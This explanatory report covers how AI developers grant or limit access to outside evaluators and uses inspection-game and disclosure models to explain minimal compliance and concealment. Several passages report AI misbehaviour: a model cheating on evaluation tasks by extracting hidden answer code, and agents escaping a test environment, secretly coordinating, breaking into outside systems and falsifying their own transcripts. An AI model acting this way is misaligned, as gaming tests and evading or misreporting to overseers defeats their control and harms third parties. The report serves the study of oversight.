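# How AI developers respond to third-party evaluators, and which audit rules make them more honest

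## What do third-party evaluators do, and what do they need from developers?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release, and since 2023 some have let outside organisations test them too. These evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or virology, and for bad behaviour, such as lying or going beyond an assigned task. They also review companies' safety documents, and in the summer of 2026 they began investigating accidents. In most cases the company decides whether evaluators get access, what they can see and how long their access lasts.

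A developer is the company that builds the AI system being examined. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. Access is the model versions, internal information, data, conversations with staff, and time that the developer gives the evaluator. An audit is stricter than an evaluation because it checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a leading AI company needs "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that definition, most of what evaluators have done so far is not auditing.

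### Who does the testing

Developers do most testing in-house and publish the results in a "system card", the report that accompanies a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that these cards often give few details of how the developer reached its results.

A developer can also hire outside testers. Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time and lets them choose their methods. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the testers then give their analyses and raw data to Google DeepMind, whose own experts rate how severe the problems are and write the report.

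An independent evaluator also does the judging. It chooses its methods, writes its own conclusions and publishes under its own name, usually after the developer has checked the text for confidential material. Some evaluators who write their own reports still ask the developer to cover their costs, so payment does not cleanly separate hired evaluators from independent ones.

Governments also test models, and they can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. The institute's 2024 essay, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, cautioned that the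 science of such tests was too young to certify a system as safe.

### What they examine

Third-party evaluators most often test models by giving them tasks and scoring what they do. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270, well beyond the range where METR trusts its own tasks. METR endorsed neither figure. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark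 scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Evaluators also review developers' risk reports, which set out a developer's evidence and reasoning about how much danger its systems pose. The evaluator judges whether the argument holds up. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, the latest on the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Such a review can cover practices inside the company that no test of a finished model would reveal, though it starts from the developer's account of what matters.

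Incident investigation is the newest of the three. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI investigated in-house and also invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

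The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and their scope did not include the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day the investigators published theirs. They had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

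### The main evaluators

The field is small, and its members differ a good deal in how they are set up:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It lives mainly on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing from them.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It worked under another charity's legal umbrella until January 2026, when Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It now has investors and a team building monitoring products.
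- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that uses philanthropic money to build open tools for understanding and overseeing AI systems.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models know about biology that could help someone cause harm, and how well their safeguards work. It asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses when it does.
- Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. As CNBC (2026) reported, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Faculty staff would work inside the company, at Anthropic's expense.
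- The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as the AI Security Institute's *About* page describes it. Until February 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

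### From GPT-4 to the summer of 2026

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, a California nonprofit. In March 2023 the team published its first evaluations, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI had given the team early access to several versions of GPT-4. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples to draw out hidden abilities), and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released. ARC Evals left its parent organisation later that year and took the name METR in December.

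METR, then called ARC Evals, ran informal pilot evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that they would affect a release. Many people thought it had audited GPT-4, but METR later clarified that it had audited neither model and had not provided meaningful oversight of either company.

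Three years later, METR still attaches a similar warning to its work. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report before publication. METR's informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

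Demand for third-party evaluators grew in 2026. The Hugging Face break-in came to light in July, followed by reports that agents from Anthropic and Meta had hacked third parties. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. At the end of the month the White House presented a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two months earlier, evaluators had occupied what CNBC called "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry.

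### Access by permission

Anyone can test a product that is on sale, and most outside assessment of AI still relies on public products and public information. METR lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of which it carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

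Public access to the leading American models leaves out much of what evaluators need. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training, to show what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. Some questions also concern what happens before release. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was arguing for embedded evaluators, a service it hopes to provide, but its point about timing is valid regardless of that interest.

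METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour mildly reassuring because it was so easy to see. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this, it would probably catch something worse. A later model that behaved better in tests might have better aims, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks nobody can tell which from a test before release. To find out, an evaluator would need to look deep into the developer's internal systems.

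Evaluators also need enough time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model called Astra before its release, but got four and cut the scope of its assessment to fit. The evaluators' own voluntary standard, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The British institute estimated in 2024 that even its lightest tier of testing, which is fully automated, takes one to two weeks, including the time staff need to check and write up the results.

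An evaluator in this position can complain or decline the work but has little else to bargain with. Developers grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues say this gives developers substantial influence over timing, scope and publication. Several of those co-authors work for evaluators and would gain from stronger rules, but METR's account of its own contract supports their claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on Apollo's board, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". NPR found no law requiring outside evaluation.

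The developer can also refuse access next time, and evaluators know it. While drafting their report on the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues were aware that an uncomfortable result might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They write that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. No public agency could have investigated instead. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes two specialists at the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who contrast the case with a plane crash, where government investigators have legal power to compel evidence. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the only people to examine the OpenAI incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

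The difference in size between evaluators and developers makes these problems worse. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. The Hugging Face investigation involved six days on site and used roughly $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is about a twentieth of what METR spent in 2024.

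### Four ways a developer can respond

A developer cooperates fully when it gives an evaluator what is needed to answer the question, even if the answer may be embarrassing. OpenAI came close to this in part of the Hugging Face investigation. It had planned a two-day visit, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, it invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI had also set the dates under examination and kept the right to redact, so a developer can be open on some points and set firm limits on others within a single engagement.

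Minimal compliance means doing only what an evaluation or rule checks, whether or not that serves its purpose. For example, a company that has promised outside testing before every release might hand over the model four days before launch, too late to fix anything serious, and then truthfully announce that outsiders tested it. SecureBio's four days with Astra are consistent with either minimal compliance or an ordinary rushed launch, and an evaluator usually can't tell which it is dealing with.

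Concealment goes further, because the developer withholds, alters or selects information to give the evaluator a more favourable view. A company might hand over a thousand transcripts of its agents at work after removing the fifty in which they misbehaved. The evaluator's report would then describe the remaining transcripts accurately but understate how often the agents misbehave. Current methods offer limited protection against this. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

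The last response is open opposition. A developer can refuse access, close a researcher's account, threaten a lawsuit or punish employees who talk to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information.

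## Why would a developer do only the minimum, or hide something?

Economists and sociologists had explanations for minimal compliance and concealment long before anyone tested a language model. Economists assume that a firm weighs costs against benefits, while sociologists assume that organisations copy whatever responsible organisations seem to do. Each explanation fits AI developers in some respects, and the two lead to different remedies.

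### The inspection game

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, in *Inspection games*, trace this family of models to work on arms control in the 1960s. Later uses include auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. The simplest version has one firm and one inspector, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

The firm can do the safety work a rule requires, or skip it. If it skips the work, it saves s when there is no inspection and loses F when there is one. An inspection costs the inspector k and always finds a violation. If the inspector misses a violation by not inspecting, the inspector loses d, in harm or in blame, and d is larger than k.

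| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | firm 0, inspector −k | firm 0, inspector 0 |
| Firm violates | firm −F, inspector −k | firm +s, inspector −d |

In every cell of this table, one side would gain by switching. If the inspector always came, the firm would comply. The inspector would then stay away to save money, the firm would start violating, and the inspector would come back. The only stable outcome is for each side to choose at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

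Let p be the probability of an inspection. The firm gets 0 if it complies. If it violates, it gains s when it isn't inspected and loses F when it is, so it expects (1 − p)s − pF. The two payoffs are equal when p = s/(s + F). Now let q be the probability of a violation. The inspector loses k by inspecting. By not inspecting, it loses d if there is a violation, so it expects to lose qd. The two losses are equal when q = k/d.

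Suppose s is 10, the penalty F is 30, k is 2 and d is 10. The inspector comes 25% of the time and the firm violates 20% of the time. If a legislature triples the penalty to 90, the inspection rate drops to 10%, but the violation rate stays at 20% because q, the violation rate, does not depend on F. Undetected violations rise from 15% of the time to 18% because the inspector comes less often.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, made this argument about speeding drivers and extended it to regulated industries. A bigger penalty deters firms at first. The agency then notices that firms are complying and inspects less, until violating is as tempting as before. Rewards for good behaviour fail in the same way. Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the inspector's payoffs. In the formula, that means making inspections cheaper (a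 lower k) or making a missed violation worse for the inspector (a higher d).

This contradicts the older economic view of crime, which dates back to Gary Becker's 1968 work. Becker's model treats the chance of getting caught as fixed, so a larger penalty does deter. With p fixed at 25% and s at 10, any penalty above 30 makes complying the better choice.

So a lot depends on whether something holds the inspector to a fixed rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector who can commit to a randomised schedule in advance gets legal behaviour for as long as inspections remain. In the example above, the firm would always comply if the inspector credibly promised to come 26% of the time. That promise is hard to keep, because inspecting a firm that always complies looks like a waste of money. A law or a protected budget can remove the temptation to stop. Tullock (1995),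 in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, objected to Tsebelis on related grounds, arguing that police officers have supervisors and cannot simply slack off when penalties rise. But even in a version where the inspector moves first, *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) found that stronger incentives for inspectors can increase violations.

Von Stengel's model also covers an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, such as one checking for thefts of nuclear material. The inspected party can count the visits, and after the last one nothing discourages a violation. A single evaluation before an AI model's release has the same weakness if the developer knows that no outsider will look again until the next model.

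### Do people behave this way?

People behave only partly as game theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a version of the inspection game at the University of Leipzig. Half of them could steal money from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points. The penalty for getting caught was 6 points in half the 30 rounds and 25 points in the rest. Perfectly strategic players would have cut inspections from 83% to 20% when the penalty rose, and kept stealing half the time. The participants inspected less, as predicted, but they also stole less.

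Rauhut and Junker argue that the full effect does not appear because people are not strategic enough. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn slowly in this kind of game. A company with lawyers and years of experience with the same evaluator may behave more as the theory predicts than laboratory volunteers do, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

In a newer experiment, inspectors did the opposite of what the theory implies. In *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), 675 people played a one-off game in which one player could take money meant for charity. When a player had deliberately chosen the penalty, the player in charge of monitoring set higher detection rates for higher penalties. The potential takers saw the penalty but not the detection rate, and they did not guess that a higher penalty meant more monitoring. Regulators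 who want a tough penalty to signal close scrutiny probably have to publish the inspection rate too.

### Where AI evaluation departs from the game

The formulas assume that an inspection always finds a violation. If it sometimes misses one, even constant inspection deters the firm only when the chance of finding the violation is above s/(s + F), which is 25% with the original numbers. If an evaluator testing a finished model would notice a skipped safeguard only 20% of the time, the developer gains by skipping it even under constant inspection.

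The inspector must also care about violations that go undetected. If d is smaller than k, the inspector always does better by not inspecting, so the firm always violates. An AI evaluator that misses a problem may lose some reputation, but it seldom suffers from the harm that follows. An evaluator that depends on the developer for future work could even lose by finding a problem. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tried to remove this incentive for pollution auditors.

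In the game, the inspector can also choose freely when to come. AI evaluators mostly need an invitation, and the company that invites them has some control over what they could find. Heyes (1994) analysed polluting firms that choose between more and less transparent technologies. More thorough inspections push firms towards transparent technology, but more frequent inspections or heavier penalties can push them towards less transparent technology, and the effect can be strong enough to worsen their environmental performance. Heyes concluded that agencies should favour thoroughness more than earlier theory suggested. AI developers face similar choices about how much of their agents' activity to log, how long to keep the transcripts, and whether to put a worry about a model in writing.

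### Rewarding what is measured

A developer can pass every inspection and still neglect safety, because inspections cover only part of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this problem using a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

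For example, suppose a safety team divides its time between improving scores on an outside evaluation and checking whether the company's own monitoring would notice a misbehaving agent. An extra hour is equally tiring on either task. An hour on scores earns a reward of a, and an hour on monitoring earns b. If a is larger than b, the team does best by spending every hour on scores. It will work on both only if a equals b. But if nobody outside can measure the monitoring work, nobody can reward it, so b is zero. The only way to keep the team working on both tasks is then to set a to zero too.

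This reasoning leads to Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result, that a flat wage with no performance bonus can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for time. But a flat wage works only if people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, which is a lot to assume of a company racing its rivals.

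This result is a reason not to attach very large consequences to a narrow set of AI tests. If a release depends on the score from one test of hacking ability, the developer has a strong reason to work on that score and little reason to look for dangers the test leaves out. This can happen without anyone lying, but strong incentives can also lead to cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's performance rating.

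Better measurement is the obvious remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two others. The first is to have some people do the tasks that are easy to measure and others do the rest, under weaker incentives. A developer could have one team prepare models for outside tests and another look for unknown problems. The second is to reduce what people gain from competing activities. The next product launch is the main competing demand on a safety team's time, so a mandatory minimum testing period would help even without rewards, because rushing the tests would no longer bring the launch forward.

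### Why silence does not always give bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made the influential argument that concealment should be self-defeating. Both considered sellers who know more than their customers and can withhold facts but can't lie about them, perhaps because customers can check whatever a seller reveals.

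Suppose each developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and every developer wants outsiders to rate its model as highly as possible. If no developer published its score, outsiders would assume the average, 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would then publish it. Outsiders would realise that the rest were all below 50 and assume 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the developer with the worst score had nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom calls the attitude behind it "extreme skepticism", meaning that the customer assumes any missing fact is as bad as it could be.

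Milgrom's result assumes that communication is free and that the customer can detect any withholding. In effect, the customer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." If these assumptions held for AI evaluators, they would hardly need legal powers, because they could ask for information and assume the worst about any developer that refused. But an evaluator usually can't verify such a statement. It may ask for an attestation, a signed statement that something it cannot check is true, but this is useful only to the extent that the developer is afraid to sign a false one.

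Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has anything to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts even when publishing them would not harm the business. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has none. On the same scale of 0 to 100, suppose outsiders think there is a 75% chance that a developer has run a particular safety test. Some silent developers then have no result to hide, and their models are average. Outsiders therefore estimate a higher score for a silent developer than they would if they knew every developer had run the test, so a developer with a poor result can stay silent and be taken for one with no result.

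The process stops at a score of about 33. At that point, half of the silent developers have not run the test, and their models average 50. The other half have run it and scored below 33, averaging about 17. The silent group as a whole averages about 33, so a developer with a lower score does better by staying silent. A third of the developers that ran the test hide the result, and outsiders can't tell which ones they are, even though they reason correctly.

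This fits AI evaluation well, because the field has few standard tests and nobody expects a developer to have run all of them. If an evaluator asks whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, "we have no results on that" is a believable reply. Making certain tests compulsory, or requiring developers to register every test they start, would help even before anyone saw the results. If outsiders were 96% sure the developer had run the test, the cut-off in the example would fall from 33 to about 17.

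Disclosure can also have drawbacks for a developer. An evaluator's report may reveal training methods to competitors or weaknesses to attackers, and preparing it takes up engineers' time. If these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 10 points on the scale, unravelling stops at 20. Outsiders assume an average score of 10 for developers that stay silent, so a developer with a score of 20 gains 10 points of reputation by publishing, just enough to offset the drawbacks. Developers below 20 stay silent even though everyone knows they have run the test. The need for secrecy may be real, but it also gives a developer with something to hide a convenient excuse.

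Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only some of the facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Evaluators who have a few days to review thousands of transcripts are in the same position as this customer. They lose less information if they, rather than the developer, choose which transcripts to read.

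Developers have less reason to hide a problem when admitting it brings some relief. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) derives the best inspection policy for a regulator that wants a firm both to comply and to report its own lapses. The regulator inspects in regular cycles but suspends inspections while the firm is openly out of compliance, so the firm gets something in return for admitting a lapse. If an evaluator instead responded to every admission with a harsher report, the developer would learn to keep quiet.

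### A worked example

A small calculation helps show how these arguments interact. A developer has to decide how carefully to do its safety work and how much to let an evaluator see. Thorough work costs 10. Paperwork that looks like thorough work costs 2 but leaves a gap, and the developer loses 20 if the evaluator finds it. The evaluator finds the gap with probability 0.2 under closed access (a finished model and a few documents) and 0.6 under open access (staff and internal systems). Open access also earns the developer 5 in credibility with customers and governments.

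| | Closed access | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough work | −10 | −10 + 5 = −5 |
| Paperwork | −2 − (0.2 × 20) = −6 | −2 − (0.6 × 20) + 5 = −9 |

The developer's best payoff is −5, from thorough work with open access. Paperwork without open access is only slightly worse, at −6. Suppose that open access also carries a risk, such as a competitor learning something. If that risk lowers the payoff by more than 1, the developer switches from full cooperation to minimal compliance. It doesn't choose thorough work without open access, because that earns no credibility and has a payoff of −10.

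Two companies with the same values and almost the same costs could therefore end up in opposite corners of the table, so a much worse outcome doesn't necessarily mean the developer is less honest. An evaluator could change the result by making redaction reliable enough to keep the secrecy cost below 1.

Now suppose a law compels open access. The developer then bears the loss from disclosure whether its work is thorough or not, so that loss no longer affects the decision. Thorough work leaves it better off by 4, even if compulsory access earns no credibility. But the access must give the evaluator more than a 40% chance of finding a gap, because paperwork saves the developer 8 and a found gap loses it 20. A law that raised the chance from 20% to 35% would impose the full loss from disclosure and still leave the developer better off doing only paperwork.

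The numbers are invented, and a real developer wouldn't know these probabilities precisely. But the calculation shows why judging access and effort separately can be misleading, because a developer's decision about one changes what it gains from the other.

### Compliance as a visible form

All of these models assume that the developer knows what good safety work would be and decides whether to do it. Sociologists have an explanation that relies less on calculation. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them. A hospital, school or company with the expected departments and procedures looks legitimate, which brings it money and support. The procedures may not suit the daily work, so the organisation lets the work differ from them. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.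 Staff maintain it by assuming that their colleagues are acting in good faith and by not inspecting one another too closely.

Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights law banned discrimination in employment but was vague about what employers had to do. Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. Employers could point to these as signs of compliance whether or not their hiring and promotion had changed, though some of the offices did change things. Edelman argued that the law's vagueness let organisations help define what counted as obeying it.

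The same conditions exist in AI safety, where nobody has firmly established what adequate safety work consists of and developers write most of their own standards. A safety framework, a system card and a contract with an outside evaluator all show that a company takes safety seriously, and the people who produce them are usually sincere. But a company can have all three and still release a model on a date its sales department chose, without anyone having decided to deceive the public. New York City's hiring-audit law gave employers a similar opportunity to comply by meeting its visible requirements.

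It matters which explanation is right. A calculating developer responds to a higher chance of detection or harsher consequences if caught, but one whose safety procedures are mostly ceremonial may respond to the same pressure by producing more documents, because it equates compliance with paperwork. An evaluator can learn more by tracing decisions than by reading policies, for example by asking whether a worrying test result ever delayed a release and who had the authority to delay it. These questions would also catch deliberate minimal compliance, so the evaluator doesn't need to work out the developer's motives first.

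### Reasons to do more than the minimum

Companies often do more than anyone checks. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explained how reputation can sustain quality that customers can't see when they buy. In the model, as summarised in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989), sellers expect future prices to exceed production costs, so they keep quality high to protect those profits. If trust brings in an extra 2 a year and the interest rate is 10%, that trust is worth about 20 today, so a company that gave it up to save 10 on safety would lose more than it saved.

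If there is only a 50% chance that customers will find out, the expected loss falls to 10 and the company has no clear reason to be careful. Reputation therefore works best against failures that users notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice. It is weaker against a neglected safeguard that might matter only once, years later, or against an accident that the public would blame on the whole industry. Evaluators can strengthen this incentive by revealing quality that customers can't see, if they can publish what they find.

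Liability has a more mixed effect. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent it, even where no rule applies. But an evaluator's report can become evidence that the developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway, so lawyers may advise against commissioning the report or putting such findings in writing. Liability encourages honest investigation only if a developer that doesn't investigate faces at least as much legal risk as one that investigates and finds a danger.

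Staff can push a developer in the same direction. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and many care about safety, so a company that treats evaluation as a formality may lose some of them or face embarrassing leaks. This pressure depends on whether employees know what the evaluators were told and feel able to object. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 suggests that employees who object could lose their jobs.

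Finally, developers need to know about their own risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face later broke into OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI was among the victims of what its precautions had missed. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, no incentive payment is needed when a company and its evaluator want the same thing. But a developer that wants to know about its risks may not want others to know. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) points out that companies gain from hearing about misconduct first, because they can check the allegation, prevent a more damaging repeat and prepare what to say. They also have a motive to keep the matter internal and play it down.

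In the worked example, suppose thorough work is worth more than 4 to the developer for its own purposes, because it prevents accidents. The developer then prefers thorough work to paperwork even without giving the evaluator open access. If the secrecy cost of open access is also above 5, the developer will do the work properly and still keep the evaluator out. From outside, it looks the same as a developer that did only the paperwork.

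## How much have AI developers let evaluators see?

At the start of 2024, AI developers rarely let outsiders test a model before release. By late 2026 the leading American companies allowed this fairly often, and OpenAI had shown three investigators more than a thousand transcripts of its agents at work. Many evaluators still get only a few days and limited information, and this affects what they find.

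### How limited access produces wrong results

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. Too little of any of these can cause a false negative, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability the model has, or a false positive, where the evaluator thinks the model is more dangerous than it is.

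Access to the model comes in four depths, each adding to the one before:

| Depth | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product, with its safeguards and usage limits |
| Black-box | Send prompts to an unreleased model and read the answers, sometimes with its written reasoning or without its safety training |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model on chosen examples, and see the probabilities behind its choice of words |
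| White-box | View and change the model's internal activity while it works |

Black-box testing often misses rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but if a million people make the request, about 1,000 of them will get it. With grey-box access, an evaluator can look up how likely the model is to give a particular answer instead of waiting for it to appear. White-box access helps with problems that prompts may never trigger, such as a backdoor (a hidden instruction that only a secret phrase sets off). As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a model that its developer keeps private.

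Information from the developer helps an evaluator interpret test results. A model that fails to explain how to grow a pathogen may not know how, or its developer may have told it not to answer. The evaluator can often tell which by reading the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model. An evaluator with the full internal results would also notice if the developer reported only those from tests with safeguards switched on, which make a model look safer than it would be if someone defeated the safeguards.

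With one to three weeks, evaluators mostly run tests they already have and find the obvious problems. They can't design a test for the new model, and often can't repeat one that went wrong. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than that, and found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. But during a long evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

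More of one kind of access can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, an evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer repeated runs, which saves time. But an evaluator who can only send prompts can't reliably find a backdoor, even with access to every document in the company.

During their first two visits to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, covering roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third visit they had a much fuller set, and only then learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published report would have left this out.

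Two months earlier, METR could easily have raised a false alarm about GPT-5.6 Sol. When it counted cheating as success, it estimated a time horizon of more than 270 hours. When it dropped the cheated attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. An evaluator with only these numbers might have announced a huge leap in ability. OpenAI's benchmark scores helped METR avoid this mistake, but its reassuring conclusion therefore rested partly on figures from the company it was evaluating.

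### What evaluators got from 2024 to June 2026

Public information in the first half of 2024 showed hardly any testing by outside evaluators before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no model evaluations between March 2023, when METR published its work on GPT-4 and Claude, and August 2024. Google DeepMind, which did more than most, gave outside groups several weeks with a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn off the model's safety filters, but gave them only black-box access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

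Evaluations became more common over the next year, and complaints shifted to how little time evaluators had. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the same day OpenAI released their system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR as warning that it had tested the models "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI (2025) presented both models as combining reasoning with tools such as web browsing and Python, so tests with simple scaffolds may have missed much of what was new.

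According to a clarification in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR did not mean its warning to suggest that OpenAI had cut testing time since o1, its previous major reasoning model. Some readers had taken it that way. The episode is evidence that testing time was short in April 2025, but not that it was getting shorter. OpenAI's launch schedule is the most likely reason testing time was short, since the evaluators had to fit their work around it.

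Government testers could get more access. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it in-depth access for its work on safeguards, including non-public tools. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies shared details of how the safeguards were built, their known weaknesses, and the scores safety filters gave particular prompts. This information lets testers target the weak points instead of guessing where they are.

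Such access did not prevent a dispute over GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. OpenAI says in the model's system card that it gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, each a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests. SecureBio had two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April, which included six weekdays. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio, but the model still refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from one of its tests. The versions it tested also differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations.

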